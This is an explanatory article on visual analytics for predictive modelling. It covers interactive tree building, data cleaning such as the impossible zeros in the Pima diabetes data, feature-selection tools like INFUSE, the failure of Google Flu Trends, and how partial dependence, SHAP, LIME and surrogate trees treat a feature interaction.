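# Visual analytics for combining human knowledge with machine learning in predictive modelling

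## What visual analytics adds to predictive modelling

In visual analytics, a person analyses data using interactive charts, maps and diagrams linked to automated computation, usually statistics or machine learning. In predictive modelling, the aim is to let people who know something about the problem inspect the data, see how a model arrives at its predictions, check those predictions and change the model where they think it is wrong.

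### Predictive models

A predictive model is a rule, learned from past cases, that outputs a value, a class or a probability for a new case. Suppose a clinic wants to know which of its patients are likely to develop type 2 diabetes within five years (the figures are invented). It has old records for 1,250 people and knows which of them later developed the disease. Each record holds the model's features, which are measured properties of the patient such as age, body mass index and fasting blood sugar. The clinic's statistician sets aside 250 records and gives the other 1,000, the training data, to a program that builds a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the features.

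The program tries many possible questions and keeps the one that best separates the patients who developed diabetes from those who did not. Here the question is whether blood sugar is below 5.6 millimoles per litre. Of the 700 patients below that level, 21 (3%) developed diabetes. The program then divides the remaining 300 by body mass index. Of the 120 patients with an index above 30, 60 developed diabetes, as did 39 of the other 180. A new patient with high blood sugar and a body mass index of 33 therefore gets a predicted risk of 50%.

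The program can continue past this point, adding questions until every group contains only sick or only healthy patients. It will then end up with rules like "aged 52, body mass index over 31.4, first seen in March", which describe two people but don't help the clinic assess anyone else. This is called overfitting. The model has fitted accidents of the available data, so it performs worse on new cases. The statistician put aside 250 records, the held-out data, to detect this drop in performance, which works only if nobody uses them to build the model. Because these records come from the same clinic and the same years as the training data, they show only how the model will do on new patients who resemble the old ones.

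Anyone can read a decision tree with three end groups. The clinic might get better predictions by averaging several hundred larger trees, but the model would then be a black-box predictor, because nobody could follow how it gets from a patient's measurements to the predicted risk. Even the three-group tree is a black box to the doctor who uses it if the software supplier refuses to disclose the questions in it.

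### From hand-built trees to a research field

People were building models by eye before anyone called it visual analytics. In *Visual Classification*, Ankerst, Elsen and colleagues (1999) let a person choose the tree's questions. Their system sorts the cases by one feature and draws each case as a pixel coloured by class, as Ankerst (2004) later explained with examples in *Visual Data Mining*. For the clinic, that would give a strip of 1,000 pixels running from low to high blood sugar, nearly all one colour at the low end and mixed at the high end. The user places a cut where the colours change, then repeats the process within each part. Users could cut a feature into as many ranges as they liked and undo earlier cuts. Most tree-building programs of the time allowed neither. Users could also ask the program to propose a cut or finish a branch.

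Ankerst distinguished this arrangement from two looser ones, in which people look at charts of the data before an algorithm runs or at charts of its result afterwards. Putting the graphics inside the algorithm lets a person intervene between its steps. Experts can then add what they know to the tree, and understand the data better than they would if they were only given a finished tree.

The term "visual analytics" came from security work. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security set up a National Visualization and Analytics Center. In 2005 a panel of researchers and government experts produced its research agenda, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Illuminating the Path*, which defined visual analytics as "the science of analytical reasoning facilitated by interactive visual interfaces". The panel had in mind intelligence analysts piecing together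 travel patterns, telephone calls and immigration records, as well as border guards and emergency workers, but it expected business and science to benefit too.

*The State-of-the-Art in Predictive Visual Analytics* (Lu, Garcia and colleagues, 2017) surveyed work on prediction in particular, selecting 72 of the 6,144 papers that the main visualization journals and conferences had published since 2010. To qualify, a system had to serve a prediction task, let the user act on at least one step of the modelling through the graphics, and support explanation as well as prediction. The survey therefore left out work that only draws a picture of a neural network. It included clustering, in which a program sorts cases into groups without being given any correct answers, alongside the more obvious tasks of predicting a number (regression) and predicting a category (classification).

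### The five steps

Lu and colleagues organise the field by the steps of building a model. They split the last of the usual four data-mining steps in two, which gives five steps: data preprocessing, feature engineering, modelling, result exploration and model selection, and validation. The analyst (the person who builds, inspects or adjusts the model through the interface) can move among the first four of these five steps in any order.

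In data preprocessing, the analyst uses an overview of the raw records to clean them. At the clinic, a bar chart of blood sugar might show a small second hump at values about 18 times too high, because one laboratory reported in milligrams per decilitre. An analyst who knows the units would convert these values, which a program would accept as they are. One system in the survey, which forecasts box-office revenue from social media, lets analysts delete irrelevant Twitter messages and then recalculates the features from the rest.

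Feature engineering means choosing and constructing a model's inputs. The system INFUSE draws a small symbol for each feature, showing how useful it was across repeated trial runs on different portions of the data, and the analyst picks a subset of the features. A person can add knowledge of what a feature means. If the clinic's records include prescriptions for metformin, a diabetes drug, that feature will look very useful, but a doctor will recognise that it is mostly a consequence of the diagnosis the model should be predicting.

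In modelling, the analyst shapes the rule itself. BaobabView, which is similar in spirit to the 1999 system, shows a decision tree whose branches vary in width with the number of cases and in colour with their class. The analyst can grow the tree, prune a branch, merge two groups or move a cut. Lu and colleagues found that systems seldom separate modelling cleanly from choosing features and looking at results, since analysts go back and forth among the three.

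After building one or more models, the analyst looks at what each gets right and wrong. Squares, a tool for models with many classes, shows each case as a small square placed by the probability the model gave it and marked by whether the prediction was correct. A model with 85% overall accuracy can still fail on one kind of patient, and displaying individual cases makes such a pattern easier to spot. The analyst can then choose between candidate models or return to an earlier step.

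Validation tests the model on held-out data. Lu and colleagues allow analysts to revise the model after seeing the result, but warn that validation must stay only loosely connected to the other steps. An analyst who checks the held-out score after every adjustment, and keeps the adjustments that raise it, has started fitting the model to the held-out cases. According to Endert, Ribarsky and colleagues (2018), in *The State of the Art in Integrating Machine Learning into Visual Analytics*, machine-learning researchers generally believed until recently that human input during model construction was unnecessary and could cause undetected overfitting. Visual analytics encourages that input, yet validation is the step its developers most often neglect.

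### Working the interface

A few interactions recur across all these steps. Linked views are several displays of the same cases side by side, such as a scatterplot of age against body mass index next to a chart of predicted risks. Brushing means dragging across part of one display to select cases, which the linked views then highlight. An analyst at the clinic could brush everyone with a predicted risk above 40% and see that most of them are older, heavier patients, along with a few thin thirty-year-olds whose cases are worth examining. Filtering removes cases that fail some condition. Endert and colleagues give the example of a slider for house prices that controls which homes appear on a map.

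None of this has to affect the model. Steering, by contrast, is any action in the interface that changes the model, whether directly or through its data, features, labels or settings. Lu and colleagues found a slightly broader category, which they call "shepherd", in 32 of their 72 papers. It also includes trying out "what if" values on a case. The same action can be used with or without steering the model. In the box-office system, analysts brush an axis to exclude films outside a range, and they can use such filters to choose which films the model learns from. They could therefore change the forecast when they only meant to tidy a chart.

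It also matters who uses the system. Lu and colleagues divide users by expertise. End users, such as a patient looking up their own risk, are expert in neither the subject nor the modelling. Domain experts, such as the diabetes specialist, know the subject. Modelling experts, such as the statistician, know the methods but lack specialised knowledge of the application. Most of the surveyed systems are for domain experts, which makes sense if the aim is to get their knowledge into the model, whether as exact labels for cases or as a hunch about which data to leave out.

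According to *What you see is what you can change* (Sacha, Sedlmair and colleagues, 2017), domain experts without a shared interface tend to run standard software on default settings that they don't know how to adapt. Modelling experts can adapt the settings but need feedback from domain experts, who must understand how the model behaves before they can give useful feedback. The two groups can work together in person, but this makes the process slower and more expensive. Sacha and colleagues propose the visual interface as a "lens" through which domain experts can work on the model themselves.

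Some people who work with a model can't adjust it. A doctor who receives a predicted risk for one patient is a reviewer, who can accept or overrule the prediction but may never see the decision tree that produced it.

### Google Flu Trends

Lu and colleagues motivate their subject with the well-known failure of Google Flu Trends. Google launched it in November 2008 and used people's searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes this share, based on doctors' reports, but with a delay of one to two weeks.

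*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), by a team from Google and the CDC, described how the model worked. Google took weekly counts for 50 million common search queries, selected those whose rise and fall best matched the CDC's figures, and fed their combined share of all searches into a linear model. The model did about as well on a held-out flu season as on the others, which suggested that it was not overfitting.

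In spring 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1, reached the United States. The correlation between Google's estimates and the CDC's figures, which had been 0.91 over the previous years, fell to 0.29 during the first wave of the pandemic. Cook and colleagues sorted the queries by topic and found that 48% of the search volume in the model concerned flu complications, such as pneumonia, or their symptoms, while queries containing the word "flu" made up 2%.

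Google introduced a revised model that September, using about 160 search queries, mostly about flu symptoms. It tracked the rest of the pandemic well, but Lazer et al. (2014) found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and at one point more than double the CDC's. A simple projection from the CDC's out-of-date figures had a lower average error (0.311) than Google's model (0.486). Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

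A person looking at the model might have suspected overfitting, but no chart of the data could have shown which queries would fail in a spring pandemic, because every season in the data, including the held-out one, was an ordinary winter season. With 50 million candidate queries and only 1,152 data points to match, some queries were very likely to fit by accident. Google's developers did check the list, and removed searches about high-school basketball, whose season happens to coincide with that of flu. Lazer and co-authors think that the need to remove such searches should have warned the developers of overfitting, and call the first model "part flu detector, part winter detector". A doctor reading the list might have raised the same suspicion, but would probably have kept pneumonia, because it is a real complication of flu and searches for its symptoms had followed the CDC's figures closely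 until 2009.

The later errors were much easier to see because they ran in the same direction for months, and each week's error helped to predict the next. A line chart of Google's estimates against the CDC's figures would have exposed them. They could also be corrected without knowing their cause. When Lazer and co-authors combined Google's estimates with lagged CDC data and the model's recent errors, the average error fell to 0.232.

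The cause was harder to find and is still partly conjecture. Lazer and co-authors suspect changes to the search engine, which began suggesting related searches in 2011 and offering possible diagnoses for symptom searches in 2012. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, were correlated with the model's errors. Someone tracking each query separately might have noticed this, but the model merged them all into one variable. Santillana and co-authors (2014) criticised this design because it ignores how individual queries vary. Outsiders could not track the queries because Google never published the list. That secrecy alone made the model a black box, since it was linear and had only one input.

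The episode is a weaker argument for human involvement than it first seems, because people were involved from the start and their pruning did not keep the model from failing. Better views of the errors and a way to recalibrate would have helped a good deal in 2011, but probably very little in early 2009. Whether visual analytics improves a predictive model therefore depends on what people can see of the data, the model and its mistakes, on what they can change, and on whether either leads to better predictions on new cases or better decisions by the people who use them.

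## Inspecting data and choosing features

A model will fit a laboratory's recording errors as readily as real differences between patients, so it helps to find the errors before training. Yet Lu and colleagues found that visual analytics systems commonly leave out data preprocessing, as well as validation. They explain that developers tend to leave cleaning to separate programs because it takes a long time and analysts rarely return to the charts that helped with it.

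### What the common displays show and hide

Most people start with a histogram, which counts how many cases fall into each range of one feature. It shows impossible values, gaps and second humps, such as the one created by the clinic's laboratory that reported blood sugar in the wrong units. It can't show an error that is visible only when two features are compared. If a nurse swaps the two numbers of a blood pressure reading and enters 80 over 120, each number looks plausible in its own histogram. A scatterplot of the two numbers puts this patient on the opposite side of the diagonal from everyone else.

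Scatterplots can hide how many patients have the same values. If the clinic records age in whole years and rounds blood pressure to the nearest ten, dozens of patients can share a single dot. The number of pairs to plot also grows quickly with the number of features, reaching 28 for eight features.

A parallel-coordinates plot avoids some of this by drawing each feature as a vertical axis, side by side, and each patient as a line that crosses every axis at that patient's value. An analyst can follow one odd patient through all the features, or brush the top of the blood-sugar axis and see where those lines go. But relations are easy to see only between neighbouring axes, and any one ordering of eight axes puts just 7 of the 28 pairs next to each other. With a large cohort, the lines also merge into a solid band. *Multivariate Visualization of Longitudinal Clinical Data* describes the same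 problem in line graphs of patients' measurements over time, where thousands of overlapping lines make individuals hard to pick out. Drawing the lines semi-transparent makes the overall pattern clearer but a single odd patient fainter.

### Projections and false clusters

A two-dimensional projection compresses all the features into two coordinates, so that patients with similar records should land near each other on a map. With many features, the map usually has to distort some distances. At most three points on a flat map can all be the same distance from one another, whereas 101 points can with 100 features. Patients whose measurements are pure noise are nearly the same distance apart. If 100 features are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the distance between two random patients averages about 14, and roughly 95% of pairs are between 12 and 16 apart.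 The map still has to put some of these patients close together and others far apart, and a viewer may mistake the gaps for boundaries between groups.

Each method distorts the data differently. Principal component analysis keeps the two directions in which the data vary most and drops the rest, so two groups that differ only in a dropped direction overlap. t-SNE instead tries to keep each patient's nearest neighbours nearby, and a setting called perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours count. It largely doesn't preserve longer distances, so the size of a cluster and the width of the gap around it mean little. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016), Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson ran t-SNE on random points from a single bell-shaped cloud. At a perplexity of 2, the map showed what looked like distinct clusters.

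Viewers also make errors when they read a plot. Eisler and Meyer (2020), in *Visual Analytics and Human Involvement in Machine Learning*, cite experiments in which the density of the points and their surroundings affected which clusters people perceived. Sohns, in a dissertation on interpreting complex models, writes that projections can distort a model's decision boundary, the dividing line between cases it puts in different classes. If a patient appears on the wrong side of that line, the projection may be the cause.

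A cluster can also exist in the data but have no clinical meaning. The patients from the laboratory with the wrong units may well form their own cluster. The analyst can check by brushing the cluster and looking at the original features in linked histograms, where the inflated blood sugars would be obvious. If nothing distinguishes the group, the analyst can rerun the projection with other settings and random starting positions. If the cluster disappears, the projection method probably created it.

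### Impossible zeros in the Pima data

A widely used public dataset contains medical measurements of 768 women of Pima heritage, aged at least 21 and living near Phoenix, Arizona, of whom 268 had diabetes. The file has no blanks, so a search for missing values finds none. But histograms show zeros in six of the eight features, and zeros are suspect in the five features listed in the table.

| Feature | Zeros | Mean with zeros | Mean without zeros |
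|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma glucose (mg/dL) | 5 | 120.9 | 121.7 |
| Diastolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 35 | 69.1 | 72.4 |
| Triceps skinfold thickness (mm) | 227 | 20.5 | 29.2 |
| Two-hour serum insulin (µU/mL) | 374 | 79.8 | 155.5 |
| Body mass index | 11 | 32.0 | 32.5 |

A clinician knows that a living person cannot have a blood pressure or body mass index of zero. Zero insulin is harder to judge, because some people with type 1 diabetes produce almost none. But no insulin value falls between 0 and 14, and brushing the 227 women with a skinfold of zero shows that all of them also have an insulin value of zero. These patterns suggest that the zeros stand for measurements nobody took. The clinician would keep the 111 zeros for number of pregnancies, which a program told to treat every zero as missing would remove.

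Recoding the zeros as missing nearly doubles the mean insulin level. The median rises from 30.5 to 125, and the correlation between insulin and glucose rises from 0.33 to 0.58. Many methods convert each feature to standard deviations above or below the mean, so the recoding also changes their input for women whose records were correct. An insulin level of 125 is 0.39 standard deviations above the mean before the recoding and 0.26 below it afterwards.

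The clinician knows that the zeros are false but not what the true values were, and many methods can't handle the blanks that replace them. Dropping everyone who lacks any of the five measurements leaves only 392 women. Filling the blanks with the median, calculated from the training data alone, keeps everyone but gives the 374 women without an insulin level the same invented one. Analysts often add a yes-or-no feature for whether a measurement was taken, because a doctor's decision to order a test can be informative.

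How much this improves predictions depends on the model. A decision tree can partly compensate for the lack of recoding, because a split anywhere between 0 and 14 separates the unmeasured women from the rest. A linear model can't separate them this way, so it treats them as the women with the least insulin.

### Choosing the patients

Someone also has to decide which patients to include in the data. This normally means writing a database query, which many medical researchers can't do. COQUITO, the system presented in *Supporting iterative cohort construction with visual temporal queries* (2016), lets them define a cohort (a group of patients) graphically, including by the order in which events happened. A researcher might first ask for everyone with a high blood-sugar result, then require that a diabetes diagnosis follow within five years. After looking at who is left, they can adjust the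 conditions and run the query again. The evidence for COQUITO consists of two case studies, one medical and one on social media. These can show that people find the system useful, but not that their cohorts lead to better models. *PCORsearch* does a similar job for PCORnet, a US network of health records for research. Users browse six standard medical vocabularies for the right codes, and the software generates the query terms.

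Making filters easy to apply also makes it easy to select an unrepresentative cohort by accident. *Visual Assessment of Cohort Divergence During Iterative Cohort Selection* warns that a simple filter can change a cohort's makeup across thousands of variables without the user noticing. If the clinic keeps only patients with two blood-sugar tests in the same year, to be sure of good measurements, it selects people whose doctors were already worried about them. The paper proposes displaying how far the filtered cohort has drifted from the original. That would catch this mistake, but it can't show how the original database differs from the wider population, because people who never see a doctor aren't in it.

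### Comparing feature rankings with INFUSE

*INFUSE* (Krause, Perer and Bertini, 2014) describes how four clinical researchers worked with a cohort of 15,038 patients. Half had a diabetes diagnosis, and the team matched each of them to a patient without one by age, sex and primary-care doctor. The records held more than 11,000 kinds of event, including diagnoses, laboratory tests, drugs and procedures. The team used feature-selection algorithms, which score each feature by how well it separates the two groups, and the INFUSE tool displayed the 859 features the algorithms picked.

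The team ran four such algorithms on ten random divisions of the data, or folds, so a feature could receive up to 40 ranks. INFUSE draws each feature as a circle with a section for each algorithm, divided into a slice for each fold. In each slice a bar grows inwards from the rim, and a longer bar means a better rank. An empty slice means the algorithm did not pick the feature. The developers had tried bars growing outwards, but users then struggled to tell a poor rank from no rank. A scatterplot arranges the circles by average rank and by how often the algorithms picked the feature. The user can then select a set of features, and the software trains four kinds of model on it and adds their scores to a table.

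When the researchers opened the display, many circles were only half full. Either the two algorithms they had long used (information gain and Fisher score) ranked the feature highly and the two new ones (odds ratio and relative risk) did not, or the reverse. This was partly because of a bug in the calculation of relative risk, which divides the share of diabetic patients who have a feature by the share of other patients who have it. A feature found only in diabetic patients caused a division by zero and got an infinite score.

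Much of the disagreement remained after the team fixed this. The new algorithms considered only whether an event appeared in a patient's record, while the old ones also used its value. If nearly everyone in both groups has had a glucose test, knowing that a patient had one doesn't help tell the groups apart, but knowing the result can. The models built from the four rankings had similar accuracy, so the team would probably have missed all this if they had only compared final scores, as they usually did.

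This is good evidence that the display can expose a software fault, but the evidence that it improves models is much weaker. In the paper's example, a decision tree scored 0.649 with features chosen by a person and 0.638 with the best automatic choice. (The score is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with diabetes above a random patient without it, so guessing gets 0.5.) With another type of model, the person's choice did slightly worse. The person had also seen rankings from all ten folds before the software scored the model on those same folds, so the small gain may be partly due to overfitting.

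The clinical judgement in the case study is also open to question. All four algorithms ranked drugs that lower blood sugar highly, and the researchers took this as a sign that the ranking made clinical sense. But the drugs could equally have ranked highly because they were prescribed after the diagnosis, as with metformin in the clinic's records, and someone would need to check whether this was the case.

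The cohort's design limits the result in two ways that a chart of feature ranks would not show. The team matched patients on age, so age can't separate the groups, although it strongly predicts diabetes in ordinary patients. Half the patients in the cohort have diabetes, so a model trained on them will greatly overstate the risk at a clinic where 12% of patients develop the disease, unless someone adjusts its probabilities.

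### Features that matter only in some subgroups

INFUSE ranks each feature over all the patients in a fold. In *Guiding feature subset selection with an interactive visualization* (2011), May, Bannach and colleagues had already objected to this kind of averaging because it hides what different groups of cases contribute to the ranking.

Suppose that 250 of the clinic's 1,000 training patients have a parent with diabetes (again, the figures are invented). Of these, 40 (16%) developed the disease, as did 80 (11%) of the other 750. A ranking algorithm might well drop the feature because this difference is small. Among the 800 patients aged 40 or over, about 12% developed the disease whether or not a parent had it. But among the 200 under 40, the figures are 15 of 50 (30%) for those with a diabetic parent and 6 of 150 (4%) for the rest, so for these patients parental diabetes may be the most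 useful feature in the file.

Their system, SmartStripes, lets the analyst inspect and change the selection. The analyst starts from an automatic ranking and looks at how much each group of patients contributes to a feature's score. The display shows that parental diabetes gets almost all of its score from patients under 40, so the analyst can keep it despite its poor overall rank. A doctor has another reason to keep it, because inherited risk often appears early. The analyst can then choose the next feature by hand or let the algorithm pick it. The display also helps with the opposite problem. May, Davey and Ruppert (2011) note in *SmartStripes* that a few atypical cases can distort a feature's score, and that the averaging may hide this too.

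*FeatureEnVi* (2021) develops the idea further by letting users divide the data into slices and compare statistics for each feature across them. Users can also combine two or three features into a new one, and a bar chart compares the resulting model with the best one so far on three measures of performance. The problem with all such systems is that there are very many ways to divide 1,000 patients, and some features will look important in small groups by chance.

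### Finding wrong labels

The recorded outcome, or label, can also be wrong. Lu and colleagues describe an early visual tool for checking labels, Prospect (2011), which trains several models on the same data and plots how far their predictions agree. If the predictions agree but contradict a patient's label, the label is suspect. If the predictions differ, the features more likely lack the information needed to distinguish the classes, and the analyst would do better to construct a new feature than to remove the patient.

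Later software automates the comparison. In a method called confident learning, a program trains a model on part of the data and predicts the rest, so that no patient's label influences the prediction for that patient. If the model gives patients recorded as diabetic an average 55% probability of diabetes, but gives 70% to someone recorded as healthy, the program flags that person's record. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied the method to ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), and had people check the flagged labels. About half were wrong, which implies an average error rate of at least 3.3%. Deleting the flagged cases without checking them would have removed about as many correct labels as wrong ones.

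Language models can also check labels by reading the case itself. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2025), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues took four datasets that label whether one text is factually consistent with another, and used the judgements of several language models to flag labels that might be wrong. Many of the flagged labels were wrong, and correcting them raised the measured performance of the models being tested. At the clinic, a language model could read referral letters and flag a patient recorded as healthy whose letter mentions starting metformin for type 2 diabetes. However, language models trained on similar text are likely to share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent doctors. An interface that shows the letter next to the label lets a doctor decide within seconds whether the label is wrong.

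COQUITO, INFUSE and SmartStripes are at least a decade old, but similar work has continued. In *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026) collected 184 systems presented at the main visualization conference from 2016 to 2025. They count data editing and feature engineering among the ways people put knowledge into a model. They also allow for users who type requests in ordinary language, an option in parts of iFuseML, a system that helps analysts deal with missing values and outliers (Sehgal, Rawat and colleagues, *Visual Predictive Analytics using iFuseML*). Xing and colleagues record separately whether a paper reports that users actually changed something or only suggests that they could. This distinction is useful because often only a system's developers have demonstrated it.

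### Where inspection breaks down

The 859 features in INFUSE make 368,511 possible scatterplots. At one second each, an analyst would need more than four days of continuous viewing to see them all. Eisler and Meyer describe a common remedy: a program scores the candidate charts and shows the most promising. But analysts then don't see the charts that score low, and a score averaged over all patients would rank the chart of parental diabetes low. Even a shortlist will contain some chance patterns, which is one reason *SMARTexplore* (2018), a table-based display for data with many features, calculates statistical significance automatically.

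Rare faults are hard to see in charts of large datasets. Five impossible glucose readings are visible in a histogram of 768 women. In a cohort of 15,000, where the tallest bar might represent 3,000 patients and measure 300 pixels, five patients would take up half a pixel. A rule that rejects any glucose reading below 20 would catch all five, but someone has to think of the rule first, and charts are most useful for finding faults that nobody anticipated.

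Experts can also introduce errors. Type 2 diabetes mostly affects older and heavier people, so an analyst who sees a thin thirty-year-old with the disease may delete the record as a typing mistake. On a chart, this patient and a blood pressure of zero both lie far from the other records, but only the zero is physiologically impossible. If analysts delete such patients, the model cannot learn about them.

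If the analyst also deletes unusual patients from the held-out data, the model will appear to improve. For example, if it gets 30 of 250 held-out patients wrong, its error rate is 12%. If the analyst then removes 10 of those 30 because they are unusual, the error rate drops to 8.3% although the model hasn't changed. Marking doubtful cases and checking them against the original records, where these exist, is safer than deleting them. A log of changes, such as the one *FeatureEnVi* keeps, lets a second person question them. The analyst can also train the model with and without the disputed cases and compare the two versions on held-out data that still contain unusual patients.

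## Showing why a model predicts what it does

A model can use clean data and sensible features badly, and its accuracy score won't show how it uses them. Most displays that show this for a black-box model rely on post-hoc explanations of its output, which are computed after training and may not match what the model does. Typically, the software feeds the model altered copies of real patient records and plots how the predictions change.

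### A model small enough to check by hand

Suppose the clinic has a model with only two yes/no features (the figures are again invented). G is 1 if the patient's blood sugar is high and 0 otherwise, and B is 1 if their body mass index is above 30. Half the patients have each feature, and the two are independent, so a quarter of the patients fall into each of the four combinations. The predicted risk of diabetes is

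$$f(G,B) = 0.1 + 0.3G + 0.1B + 0.2GB$$

This gives 0.10 for a patient with neither feature, 0.20 with a high index alone, 0.40 with high blood sugar alone and 0.70 with both. The average is 0.35. The last term is an interaction. It adds 0.2 only when both features are present, so the effect of each feature depends on the other. A doctor sees the 0.70 for a patient with both features and wants to know where it comes from.

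### Curves for one feature

A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. The software sets feature *j* to some value *v* for every patient, leaves their other features as recorded, and averages the predictions:

$$PD_j(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(v,\, x_{i,-j})$$

Here *N* is the number of patients and $x_{i,-j}$ stands for patient *i*'s other features. In the example, the average prediction is 0.15 if nobody has high blood sugar and 0.55 if everybody does, so the plot rises by 0.40. For body mass index, it rises by 0.20, from 0.25 to 0.45.

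High blood sugar adds 0.30 to the risk for patients with a lower index and 0.50 for those with a higher one, but the plot shows only the average, 0.40, which is not the increase for any patient. In a worse case, a feature that raises the risk for half the patients and lowers it equally for the other half would produce a flat line, as if the model didn't use it.

A single-case curve plots the prediction for one patient, $f(v, x_{i,-j})$, as one feature varies, without averaging. For the doctor's patient, the blood-sugar curve runs from 0.20 to 0.70. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) calls this a ceteris-paribus ("other things equal") profile and calls many such curves drawn together an individual conditional expectation plot, though other writers use both names for the single curve. Drawn together, the example's curves form two groups with different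 slopes, which reveals an interaction. The analyst has to colour the curves by body mass index to find out which feature is responsible.

### Changing one patient's values in Prospector

Krause, Perer and Ng (2016), in *Interacting with Predictions*, made these curves interactive in a system called Prospector. It lists a patient's features, each as a bar coloured by the predicted risk at every possible value, with a round marker at the patient's value. The user drags a marker and the prediction changes immediately. Prospector works with any kind of model because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The user can also make up a patient who isn't in the data. When there are many features, the user can sort them by their importance for this patient or by how much changing them would alter the prediction, in which case a white marker shows the suggested new value.

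If the doctor drags blood sugar from high to normal, the predicted risk falls from 0.70 to 0.20. If they put it back and lower the body mass index instead, the risk falls to 0.40. These reductions, 0.50 and 0.30, add up to more than the whole risk. Making both changes lowers the risk by only 0.60, to 0.10, because either change alone removes the risk due to the interaction between the two features, so adding the separate reductions counts it twice. A user who tries one feature at a time and adds the reductions will therefore overestimate their combined effect.

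The most convincing example from Prospector involves a fault in the data. *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* (Krause, Perer and Bertini, 2016) shows a partial dependence plot for glucose in which the risk should rise steadily but dips sharply at the average value. A histogram below the plot shows that most patients have exactly that value, because someone had filled in missing measurements with the average. The model's prediction at that point therefore mostly reflected patients whose glucose had not been measured. The published evaluation is a case study of data scientists working on models of diabetes onset, and Krause and colleagues describe their evidence as anecdotal.

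The suggested changes are riskier, because they can lead the doctor to read the model causally. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, point out that engineers give plots of statistical relationships to decision-makers who want to know what would happen if they intervened. If the clinic had left metformin prescriptions in its model, changing "takes metformin" to "no" would probably lower the predicted risk a great deal. Suggesting that change to a patient would be terrible medical advice, even though it describes the model correctly.

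### Dividing a prediction among its features

Doctors often want a list of how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The SHAP method provides one for predictive models by using Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide the winnings of a cooperative game. It starts from the average prediction, 0.35, then fixes the patient's features one at a time and records how the average changes.

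If blood sugar comes first, the average rises to 0.55, a gain of 0.20, and adding body mass index brings it to 0.70, a gain of 0.15. In the other order, body mass index contributes 0.10 and blood sugar 0.25. The Shapley value is a feature's average gain over all orders, here 0.225 for blood sugar and 0.125 for body mass index. Together they make up the whole difference between 0.35 and 0.70. With *p* features, the formula is

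$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *P* is the set of all features and *v(S)* is the average prediction when the features in *S* have the patient's values and the rest vary. Twenty features have over a million subsets, so software usually estimates the values by sampling or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

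The method splits the interaction equally between the two features, so one patient's bars don't reveal it. The interaction makes this patient's prediction 0.05 higher than adding up the two partial dependence curves would give, and each feature's bar gets 0.025 of this. Comparing patients can reveal the interaction, because a patient with the same high blood sugar but a lower body mass index gets 0.175 for blood sugar instead of 0.225. The bars also don't show what would happen if a feature changed. Normal blood sugar would lower this patient's predicted risk by 0.50, not 0.225, because Shapley values compare the patient with the average patient and not with the same patient after a change.

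LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) instead fits a simple model around one patient. The software makes up variations of the patient, asks the black box to predict each one, and fits a linear formula that gives more weight to the closer variations. It chooses *a* and the coefficients $b_j$ to minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\Bigl[f(z) - a - \sum_j b_j z_j\Bigr]^2$$

where *z* is a variation and *π(z)* its weight. This formula has no product term, so the interaction ends up in the coefficients, by an amount that depends on the weights. If all four combinations in the example count equally, the coefficients are 0.40 for blood sugar and 0.20 for body mass index, and the formula predicts 0.65 for a patient whose actual prediction is 0.70. If each changed feature cuts a variation's weight to a quarter, they become 0.46 and 0.26, and the prediction 0.69. With still narrower weighting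 they approach 0.50 and 0.30. The user may never learn which weighting the software used.

### Surrogate rules

A surrogate is an interpretable model trained to imitate the black box. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) explains that it takes the original features as inputs but learns from the black box's predictions instead of the true outcomes. A surrogate tree for the example would first split on blood sugar, which accounts for 76% of the variance in the predictions. Adding a split on body mass index only for patients with high blood sugar raises this to 98%. The interaction is easy to see because the second split appears on just one branch. A black box with hundreds of features might need a tree too large to read, and the analyst has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller one.

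The table shows the results for the patient with both features.

| Display | High blood sugar | Body mass index over 30 | Treatment of the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, from no to yes | +0.40 | +0.20 | Averaged over all patients |
| Single-case curve, from no to yes | +0.50 | +0.30 | Counted in full for both features |
| Shapley value, against the average patient | +0.225 | +0.125 | Split equally |
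| LIME coefficient, equal weights | +0.40 | +0.20 | Averaged over the variations |
| LIME coefficient, closer variations favoured | +0.46 | +0.26 | Mostly counted for both features |
| Three-group surrogate tree | First question | Second question, on one branch | Visible as a branch |

These figures are all calculated correctly, but they differ because the methods measure different things. If a display labels its bars only "importance", the doctor can't tell which one they show.

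### Correlated features and impossible patients

In real patients, blood sugar and body mass index tend to rise together, and many pairs of features are much more closely related. Suppose the clinic's records include weight as well as body mass index. To plot partial dependence at an index of 45, the software assigns that index to every patient, including one who weighs 50 kilograms and would have to be about 1.05 metres tall. The model wasn't trained on such people, so its predictions for them are extrapolations, but they count in the average like any others. Prospector greys out values known to be impossible. This prevents a blood pressure of zero, but limits on individual features can't rule out impossible combinations.

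In an extreme version of the example, every patient has either both features or neither. The formula above then predicts 0.70 for patients with both and 0.10 for patients with neither. The model 0.1 + 0.6G, which ignores body mass index, makes the same predictions, so no held-out data from this clinic could distinguish the two. Their partial dependence plots still differ, because the plots include predictions for patients with only one of the features, and no such patients exist.

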